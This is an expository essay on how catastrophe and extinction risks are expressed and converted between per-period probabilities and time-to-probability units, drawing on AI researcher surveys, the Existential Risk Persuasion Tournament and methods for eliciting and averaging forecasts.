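A fixed-time unit gives the probability of a catastrophe within a set period, as in "5% per century". A fixed-probability unit gives the time it takes for the cumulative risk to reach a set probability, as in "30 years to a 10% chance". The Metaculus clock has a dial but uses a fixed-time unit, because the position of its hand is the chance of extinction by 2100 converted into hours. On a clock that used a fixed-probability unit, the distance to midnight would represent real years.

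Geoffrey Hinton's forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years without strict regulation fits either unit, since it pairs one time with one probability. Converting it to a different pair, such as the chance over a century or the number of years until the chance reaches 50%, requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time.

### Converting at a constant hazard rate

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate h never changes. The yearly formula used so far, P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, treats each year as a single draw. If we cut every year into n equal slices, each with a chance of h/n, the probability of getting through T years is (1 − h/n)^(nT). As the slices get thinner this approaches exp(−hT), so the probability of catastrophe within T years is

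P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

Solving for T gives the time at which the probability reaches a chosen value P:

T(P) = −ln(1 − P) / h

At low rates, the yearly and continuous formulas give nearly the same probability. A rate of 1% a year gives 63.4% over a century with the yearly formula and 63.2% with the continuous one.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If that risk were constant, h would be −ln(5/6)/100, or about 0.18% a year, and the probability would build up like this:

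| Chance of catastrophe | Years until the chance reaches it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 58 |
| 50% | 380 |
| 90% | 1,263 |

All four rows describe the same danger, but 5.5 years sounds much more urgent than 380 years. The 380-year figure is not Ord's forecast, because it assumes a constant rate, which he does not claim. The precipice of his title is a period of unusually high risk, which he thinks can't last because humanity will either bring the dangers under control or succumb to one of them.

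Flood engineers use a related unit, the return period. A "100-year flood" is a flood level that a river has a 1% chance of reaching in any given year, and its return period of 100 years is 1/h. Putting T = 1/h into the formula gives 63% whatever the value of h, so a return period is a fixed-probability unit with the probability set at 63%.

A century has a 37% chance of passing without a 100-year flood, although the name also suggests that one will occur every century. If the climate and the riverbed stay the same, the chance of such a flood next year is still 1%, even if one happens this year. A family that lives on the bank for 30 years has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. Ord's rate, if constant, would correspond to a return period of 548 years, and humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting that long. The word "return" makes no sense, however, for an event that can happen only once.

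### When the hazard rate changes

With a changing hazard rate, the survival probabilities still multiply, so the rates in the exponent add up:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

H(T) is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the rates up to time T. The time to a given probability P is the first T at which H(T) equals −ln(1 − P). Finding it requires the whole curve of H up to that point, whereas a figure such as "20% per century" gives H at only one date.

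Here are three futures that all carry a 20% risk this century:

| When the danger falls | Hazard rate | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, for ever | 0.22% a year | 47 | 311 |
| In the first decade only | 2.2% a year, then zero | 4.7 | never |
| In the last decade only | zero for 90 years, 2.2% a year, then zero | 94.7 | never |

A scale in percent per century would give all three futures the same reading, though a government in the second has to act at once and a government in the third has decades to prepare. A scale in years to 10% distinguishes them but omits whatever happens after that point. Two dangers that reach 10% at the same time get the same reading, even if one then vanishes and the other grows to near-certainty a year later.

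Extending a short forecast is as unreliable as subdividing a long one. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would become more than 65% over a century if the rate stayed constant. Someone who expects the danger to peak when AI first outgrows human control, after which people will have either solved the problem or died, could accept the first figure and reject the second.

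#### A model in which the risk falls by itself

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, worked out an example based on the doomsday argument. This argument treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever be born. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If trillions were still to come, we would be among the very first, which would be a surprising coincidence. From this reasoning, plus an assumption about how the sizes of civilisations vary, Simpson derives a formula for the total number of births N:

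P(N > x) = r / x

Here r is the number of births so far and x is any larger number. The total therefore has a 50% chance of staying below 2r, which would leave at most another 100 billion births. At 140 million births a year, close to the rate of the past few decades, 100 billion births would take 714 years. Simpson gives the median survival time as about 700 years.

He also puts the risk during this century at about 0.2% a year, with a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the century. At a constant 0.2% a year, the chance of extinction would reach 50% after 347 years, about half his figure of 714 years. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because a 13% risk over the 84 years from 2016 to 2100 is 0.17% a year, which would put the 50% point at about 420 years. The rest arises because his formula implies a hazard rate that falls over time. With r fixed at 100 billion, the probability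 of surviving another t years is 714 / (714 + t), so the hazard rate is 1 / (714 + t) and halves over the next 714 years. It falls because each century that humanity survives adds to the number of past births, and the formula then allows for more future births.

The median survival time in this model is finite, but the average is infinite because the probability of surviving falls too slowly over time for the average to converge. A scale that reported "expected years left" would therefore show infinity for a model with a 13% chance of extinction by 2100.

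The model's natural unit is people, not years. Simpson points out that the argument limits the number of future people, so a lower birth rate would spread the same number over more time. If births halved tomorrow and stayed at that level, the median would rise from about 700 years to about 1,400 without any change in the formula.

The doomsday argument has many opponents, who usually object that we are more likely to exist at all in a universe with more people, which would cancel the pessimism. Simpson replies that a large number of observers can equally come from many small civilisations or a single enormous one. Whoever is right, the model shows that two people can agree on this century's risk but differ by a factor of two on the median.

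### When there is no median date

At a constant hazard rate, the cumulative probability of a catastrophe approaches 100%, so it reaches every lower level at some date. If the rate falls towards zero fast enough, the cumulative probability levels off below 100%. For example, if the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 30%, there is a time to 10% and a time to 20%, but no median date, because the probability never reaches 50%.

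Forecasters often ask when an event will happen, assuming that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such a forecast for AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute first asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

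"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition that AGI is built by 2100, to which the experts' median answer was 80%. Multiplying their conditional probabilities of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 by that 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 by linear interpolation. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the individual products. If the experts had instead given a 40% chance of AGI by 2100 and kept the same conditional dates, the conditional median would still have been 2050, but the overall chance would have been only 20% by 2050 and would not have reached 50% by 2100.

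The condition matters even more for extinction, which most forecasters consider unlikely. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance by 2100 can consistently name 2070 as the median date if it happens by 2100. That person gives extinction a 0.5% chance by 2070, but a reader who heard only the date would think the chance was 50%.

### Averaging several forecasters

Suppose one forecaster puts the hazard rate at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The first expects the chance of catastrophe to reach 50% in 69 years, and the second in 6,931 years. Somebody who wants a single answer can average their hazard rates, their 50% times, or their survival curves, meaning the probabilities they give for getting through to each date. The results are very different:

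| Average of | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rates | 137 | 40% |
| Survival curves | 340 | 32% |
| 50% times | 3,500 | 2% |

For the last column, the first and third rows treat the average as a new constant rate.

Averaging the survival curves is correct for anyone who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right and that each is equally likely to be. Although each forecaster believes in a constant hazard rate, the resulting rate falls with time, because every year without a catastrophe is evidence for the more optimistic forecaster. It starts at 0.505% a year, the plain average, and falls to 0.04% after 340 years. Averaging the rates doesn't account for this evidence, so it works over a few years but not over centuries. Averaging the times is worse, because the result depends almost entirely on the optimist's 6,931 years. Changing the pessimist's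 answer from 69 years to one week would change the average by less than 1%.

The median of a group avoids the problem. With three forecasters, the one with the middle hazard rate also has the middle time. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, also gives the same forecast in either unit as long as both rates are constant. Here it gives 0.1% a year, which is equivalent to 693 years. It doesn't work when a forecaster answers "zero" or "never", as people asked about the far future quite often do.

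### Putting the same question in both units

The formulas assume that people have a single curve in mind and would report points from it in either unit. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has tested this assumption in surveys of AI researchers. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. They also asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction, but compared the two units only on questions about when AI will reach certain milestones. The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

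*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey round, which randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Half were given fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each. (For high-level machine intelligence the last period was 40 years, because of a mistake in the first survey that the team kept for comparability.) Each respondent used the same format throughout. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the probabilities at each date, which is equivalent to averaging survival curves.

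Random halves of the same population estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave it a 50% chance within 17 years. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. If the hazard rate were constant, it would be 4.1% a year for the first group and 2.0% a year for the second.

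The difference can't be blamed on curve fitting, because it is there in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out for the same survey:

| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

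Twenty years thus corresponded to a 50% chance in one group and a 30% chance in the other. The gap was larger for the question about when machines could replace retail salespeople. The median respondent given fixed years put the chance at 50% by 2043, while about 85% of respondents given fixed probabilities named an earlier year for the 50% point.

Grace and colleagues gave both formats equal weight, and their combined date for a 50% chance was 2047. This was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date of 2060, and they present the change as one of their main findings. The gap between the formats is larger, at 17 years. Fixed probabilities alone would have given about 2040 and fixed years alone about 2057, so the combined date depends heavily on how the formats are weighted. The trend is still real, since both surveys used both formats and even the 2057 date is earlier than 2060.

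The same effect appeared earlier in the 2016 survey and among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, according to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*. That page calls the evidence modest, and AI Impacts had not found the bias elsewhere. Baobao Zhang and colleagues also found it in a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), called for research on what causes the bias and which format is more accurate. Both questions remain unanswered. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate, and they compromise by weighting the two results equally, although the two can't both be right.

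Some of the milestones are close, so their outcomes could eventually show which format did better. The experiment did not cover catastrophes, so those outcomes would not show which format is better for them. If the effect also applies to catastrophes, a clock showing years to a 10% chance will look more alarming than a scale in percent per century, even if one group of experts is split at random between the two formats.

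#### Whose curve, and which point on it

The surveys also give reason to doubt that experts think in constant rates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, in which the median answers for the automation of all labour were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. A constant rate that reaches 50% after 100 years would reach 10% after only 15, and 90% after 332. The answers imply a rate of about 0.2% a year for the first 50 years, 1.2% for the next 50 and 1.6% for the century after that. One would expect a rising rate for a technology that still needs a lot of work, though each figure is a separate median and may not reflect any one respondent's view.

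Whether a forecast seems to have moved earlier or later can depend on the probability chosen. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the date for a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 to 2027.

The answer "never" causes a different problem, because the number chosen to represent it can dominate an average of years. Grace and colleagues recorded it as 100 million years, and say that the exact number made no difference to their analysis, which averages probabilities. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean time to a 10% chance of full automation of all occupations is about 508,000 years, while the median is 40. One "never" in every 200 answers is enough to produce a mean of that size.

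Averaging probabilities gives results that look more reasonable, but the averaged curve has a long tail. For the automation of all occupations, it reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, with hardly anybody in between. As with the two forecasters above, the respondents who expect early automation determine the early part of the average curve, and those who doubt it determine the late part.

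#### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098.

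It is unclear whether this round repeated the random split. Portfolio reports that respondents named the year in which the probability would reach 50%, which is the fixed-probability question, and does not mention a second group. The journalist may have simplified a design that had not changed. But if AI Impacts did drop the fixed-years half, the move from 2047 to 2042 would not be evidence that researchers had changed their minds, because the fixed-probability half of the 2023 sample had already given a date of about 2040.

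### Does the length of the window register?

Percentages for a fixed period are also hard to interpret if people give much the same number whatever the period is. At a constant rate, a 5% risk per century is a 0.5% risk per decade. Someone who answers 5% for both either believes that all the danger lies in the next ten years or is expressing a general level of worry, and converting the answer doesn't show which. If 5% per decade is taken literally and the rate is constant, the risk over a century is 40%.

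In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power, without naming a period. They asked another 655 the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5% in both groups. The mean was 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors, which may well be due to chance.

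This looks like insensitivity to the time window, but the answers could also be reasonable. A researcher who expects machines to surpass people within a few decades may think that AI will either have caused a catastrophe or stopped being a danger well before the century ends, so the two questions would have nearly the same answer. Comparing a decade with a century would be a better test, because few people could defend the same percentage for both.

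Respondents do adjust their answers to the time period when they see several periods at once. Those asked about fixed numbers of years gave median chances of 10%, 30% and 50% for high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years. But seeing three periods side by side makes it obvious that the answers should rise, whereas each respondent saw only one version of the extinction question. Newspaper readers, too, usually see a single percentage for a single period, with no others for comparison.

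The periods confused some people even when shown side by side. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave lower probabilities for longer periods, which can't be right because a longer period includes the shorter one. A few of them gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the milestone had to fall in exactly one of three separate periods. The researchers removed these answers.

When the question fixed the probability, some people made a different mistake and gave a calendar year instead of a number of years, writing 2033 when they meant 10. The researchers corrected this by subtracting 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. The correction is sensible, but it would change a sincere answer of 2,500 years to 477.

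### Choosing a unit

Hazard rates and fixed-period probabilities are better units for combining several causes of catastrophe. If the causes act independently, their hazard rates add, but the times they take to reach a given probability do not. Suppose one danger would take 50 years to reach a 10% chance of catastrophe and another would take 100. At constant rates, the two together would reach 10% in about 33 years, the inverse of 1/50 + 1/100. Fixed periods also suit decisions with a known lifespan. A government considering a 20-year treaty needs the chance of war over 20 years. If it had only a figure for the century, it would have to guess how the risk is spread over that time.

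Long periods are a poor choice for high risks, because the percentages are all close to 100%. Rates of 2% and 4% a year give 86% and 98% over a century, so doubling the rate looks like a modest increase in risk. The times to a 50% chance, 35 years and 17 years, show the doubling clearly. A shorter period would also help, because the same rates give 18% and 33% over a decade.

A fixed probability is more useful for setting deadlines. Suppose a country wants at most a 1% chance that a catastrophe comes before its food reserves are ready. If Ord's rate stays constant, the country has five and a half years to build them. The chosen probability should be low because planners rarely accept a 50% chance of being too late, and because the cumulative probability may never reach 50%.

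A public clock that showed the number of years until the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 10% would have the advantage of displaying a real quantity, but viewers could easily mistake it for a countdown. At a constant hazard rate, a clock that read 58 years in 2026 would still read 58 years in 2027, because the period is always measured from the present. Viewers would need an explanation of why the reading had not changed and why nothing in particular will happen when the 58 years are over.

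In either unit, two numbers are much better than one. Adamczewski asks people who cite the AI surveys to report two points on the curve instead of only the median year. His own summary, which pools the questions about tasks and occupations, is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For catastrophes, the chances within ten years and within a hundred would distinguish the three futures that share a 20% risk this century. The ten-year chance is 2% if the danger is constant, 20% if it all comes in the first decade, and zero if it all comes in the last.

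## Where the input probabilities come from

Even a fully defined conversion gives an inaccurate result if the input probability is inaccurate. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. On the Metaculus clock, the experts' median puts the hand exactly 72 minutes closer to midnight than the superforecasters' median does, and nobody knows which median is closer to the truth.

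People who estimate extinction risk mostly count past events, multiply the probabilities of successive steps, or ask other people for their estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of the field, also covers philosophical arguments such as the doomsday argument. It finds benefits and limitations in every technique.

### Counting past events

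Analysts estimate the rate of floods or plane crashes by dividing the number of past events by the time observed. Human extinction has never happened, but a long record without it still sets a rough ceiling on the rate. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes had carried an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, humanity would have had only a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is probably lower than that, or below about 0.1% per century.

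Estimating the extinction rate from our own survival has a weakness, because anyone who counts past extinctions of their own species will find none, however high the rate was. Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival helps. Craters on the Moon, for example, show how often large asteroids strike.

The record for man-made dangers is far too short to give a useful upper limit on their probability. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without ending civilisation. If the hazard rate were 3.6% a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 5%, so at the 5% level the record rules out only higher rates. A rate of 3.6% a year would mean a chance of more than 97% that civilisation ends within a century. Near misses such as the one aboard the submarine B-59 add some evidence, but somebody has to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

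### Multiplying the chances of successive steps

A step model splits a catastrophe into stages and multiplies the chance of each stage, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that a nuclear war by 2100 has a 10% chance, that it has a 30% chance of growing into an all-out exchange, that the smoke then has a 20% chance of ruining harvests for years, and that such a famine has a 1% chance of leaving no survivors. (All four numbers are invented.) The chance of extinction by this route is

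0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.00006, or 0.006%

Engineers extend the idea in fault trees, which also include points where any one of several failures is enough to cause the next.

Splitting an estimate into steps makes it easier to criticise, because a critic can dispute one probability without disputing the rest. The early steps may also have some data behind them, but the last step has none, and an error there changes the result by the same factor. Errors in different steps multiply, so if each of four probabilities is too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 16. The result covers only the routes to catastrophe that the modeller thought of.

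### Surveys, tournaments and prediction platforms

When data and models can't provide a probability, researchers ask people to estimate it. Surveys are quick and can reach thousands of people, as AI Impacts' surveys did, but respondents usually answer alone and nobody challenges their reasoning. In a forecasting tournament, participants work on the same questions for weeks or months. The organisers can ask participants to explain their answers and can pay them for good ones. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus keep questions open for years, so forecasts can be updated as news arrives, but the forecasters are self-selected.

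None of these methods gives people practice at forecasting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Rewarding accuracy can even encourage forecasters to understate the risk, since someone who answers 0% to an extinction question gets the top score if humanity survives and can't be penalized if it doesn't.

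### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). The organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier authors had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

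A fall in the world's population to 5,000 counted as extinction. A commenter on Morris's post pointed out that this means losing 99.99994% of humanity, and guessed that many forecasters had a loss of 99% to 99.99% in mind. Such a loss would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive, and is presumably much more likely than a fall to 5,000.

Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, published an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages:

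1. Participants made their first forecasts in private.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other before revising again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Everyone forecast extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They also explained their answers at every stage, which produced more than five million words. These were the final medians for extinction by 2100:

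| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields. Karger drew attention to the last row, which shows that the two groups agreed on the risk from natural causes. If experts were simply gloomier about everything, they would have given a higher figure there too. The groups differed by a factor of seven or eight on AI and nuclear war, which lack the long record that exists for natural causes.

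Estimates differ even in how they rank the risks. The median superforecaster thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates that an engineered pathogen is thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Extinction and existential catastrophe are not the same, but that difference hardly accounts for a reversal of this size.

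#### Why the groups did not converge

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. On extinction from AI, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the scale. On an evenly spaced clock, the gap between the groups shrank from 79 minutes to 38, but the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger puts little weight on the change.

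Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. This is less puzzling if the participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that events would not soon prove them wrong, than if they weighed evidence as Bayesians should. To support this explanation, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

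The make-up of the expert group is another reason for caution. According to comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a special interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 6% is therefore the median for experts who volunteered and stayed, and other specialists might well have given a different figure.

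In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a longer exchange. Karger gives the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics. After spending 50 to 100 hours each, the participants mostly understood one another's arguments but had barely changed their estimates. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might settle the disagreement, but they expected the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

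The two groups disagreed far less over a longer period. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, which included the death of half of humanity and a large fall in wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when the danger will come, but a scale with a window ending in 2100 would show it as a dispute about how great the danger is.

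#### What happened to the short-range forecasts

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50.

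The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction of no change. The participants with the best short-range forecasts did not hold distinctive views on extinction. The outcomes so far therefore give no reason to prefer either the 1% or the 6% estimate.

### The same people, asked in percentages and in odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Their median estimate was 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

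The institute then returned to the same group, this time first showing them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The first figure is 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

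The comparison can't show what caused the drop, because the examples and the answer format changed together. The respondents were also answering for the second time and may have reconsidered. To separate these causes, researchers would need to randomly assign respondents to four groups, which would answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples.

There is some evidence that the examples affected people's answers. In a further survey the institute removed the lowest example, and several people chose the lowest one that was left. Karger suggests that they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or that they may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and picked whatever number on the list expressed it.

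The format may also have affected the estimates. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, and someone who thinks in that range may give far too large a number for a remote risk. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. Odds can also change how large a risk feels. *1-in-X bias* describes five experiments in which 975 adults judged a risk of disease as higher when it was written as "1 in X" than as the same ratio with larger numbers, such as "10 in 10X". If "1 in X" makes a risk feel larger, people would need a larger X to express the same worry. But the experiments tested how people read risks, not how they state them, and did not compare odds with percentages.

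The change in wording moves the reading of any scale built on these answers, though by very different amounts:

| Scale | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced 24-hour clock | 22 h 48 min | 24 h, less 0.006 s |
| Clock with p = exp(−t / 92.8 s) | 4 min 38 s | 25 min 33 s |
| Years to a 10% chance, at a constant rate | 160 | 123 million |

On the evenly spaced clock, the hand moves by 72 minutes, exactly the distance between the experts' median and the superforecasters' median. On the scale in years, the risk moves from the timescale of someone's great-grandchildren to that of the dinosaurs.

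The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed with the answer format. It was 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. This suggests that people can compare dangers more consistently than they can estimate the probability of any one of them, although two pairs of medians are weak evidence.

#### Would experts shift too?

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Their answers may well shift less than the public's, since many of them had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even a thousandth of the public's shift would divide the experts' 6% by 750, leaving 0.008%.

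The answer format may also affect experienced forecasters. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) collected forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the number by the same factor. The forecasters kept giving some probability to nearly impossible outcomes. The researchers suspect that the scale caused this and that the answers may not match what people meant, but they did not test the idea. The wide spread happened to help because it included the large values where the true number fell.

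The institute has been working on better ways to ask people for probabilities. Morris describes plans to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, to test them in simulated worlds where the right answer is known, and to ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. Karger tried the last method on Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer. She first put the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she revised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual 1 in 50,000. The example made her answer more accurate, though examples can also distort answers.

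Pavel Atanasov was then leading a large experiment on such questions for the institute. After a few hundred people had been tested, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether this would hold up. In its review of the resolved questions, the institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Combining several forecasts into one

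Suppose five people put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 1% and the mean is 9.2%. A third method takes each person's odds, p / (1 − p), averages their logarithms and converts the result back into a probability. Here it gives 0.8%. The table shows what happens when one person's answer changes:

| Change | Median | Mean | Mean of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
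| None | 1% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 1% | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| Highest answer rises from 40% to 80% | 1% | 17.2% | 1.1% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the person who gives the highest estimate. The mean of log odds correctly treats a fall from 0.01% to 0.0001% as a large change of opinion, but it gives great influence to people who write a string of zeros without much thought. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

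Like the geometric mean, the mean of log odds fails when somebody answers exactly 0%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, an independent analysis of the tournament's data, found zeros in all four categories of extinction risk it examined, most of them from superforecasters. Its author supposed that these forecasters meant "astronomically low", but excluded their zeros, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely sure. Excluding them raises the result because it removes the most optimistic forecasters.

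Medians also don't add up across causes. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes sum to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. This gap can arise even if forecasters assign no probability to unknown dangers. For example, if three people each give 3% to a different cause and nothing to the others, the median for each cause is zero, but the median total is 3%.

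### Dependence between risks

If several dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. In a discussion on the EA Forum, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths use this product to compare two programmes that each raise the chance of surviving a different danger by the same small amount. Under independence, the same improvement raises overall survival more when it is made against the greater danger. For example, if the chance of surviving one danger is 50% and the other 90%, an extra percentage point on the first raises overall survival by 0.9 points, and an extra point on the second raises it by 0.5.

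Daniel Holz found that even mild links between dangers change his totals radically. This looks surprising at first, because if the separate figures stay fixed, dependence can't double the total calculated by assuming independence. For example, if two dangers each have a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one does so is 19% if they are independent, 10% if they always strike together, and 20% if each rules out the other.

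The large changes occur when separate estimates leave out the links between risks. Suppose a severe drought has a 30% chance, and nuclear war has a 5% chance without the drought and 25% with it. An expert who considers nuclear war alone, in a world like today's, will answer 5%. The full probability is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25%, or 11%, more than twice the expert's answer.

Links between disasters can matter even more for extinction, because a second disaster may kill those who survived the first. If it takes both a war and a pandemic to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance, the chance of extinction is 1% if they are independent and 10% if the war always leads to the pandemic.

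Errors in the estimates are also correlated. Tournament participants who gave higher figures for AI tended to give higher figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. If that reflects a general feeling about how fragile the world is, a panel that overestimates one risk will probably overestimate the others, and its errors will add up in the total instead of cancelling out.

### Are such numbers too weak to publish?

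*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015) quotes John Maynard Keynes's view that on some matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". A question whose median answer falls by a factor of 750,000 between two surveys looks like a good example. A figure such as 0.38% looks like a measurement, and readers will repeat it without its caveats. Rodriguez told Karger that she found it unnerving that the differences between people's answers might come from how they handle small numbers rather than from their arguments.

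Karger replied that people base decisions on such forecasts anyway. In hearings and policy debates, he said, participants assume the risk is large enough to matter but seldom state how large they think it is, so nobody can tell where they disagree. He would keep the numbers and report more uncertainty around them.

A vague indicator is open to the same problem. The members of a board that sets a clock also have to judge events that have never happened, and the examples they have just discussed may sway them too. Outsiders couldn't detect this, because the board gives no figure to compare with a second one. The institute discovered the weakness of the public's estimates only because it asked for numbers twice.

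Some critics of forecasting, including the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, prefer to warn of disasters that could bring down whole systems and accept many false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) argues that it is unclear how anyone could justify such extreme caution without tacitly judging how probable these disasters are. It also concedes that nobody knows how much training improves such judgments.

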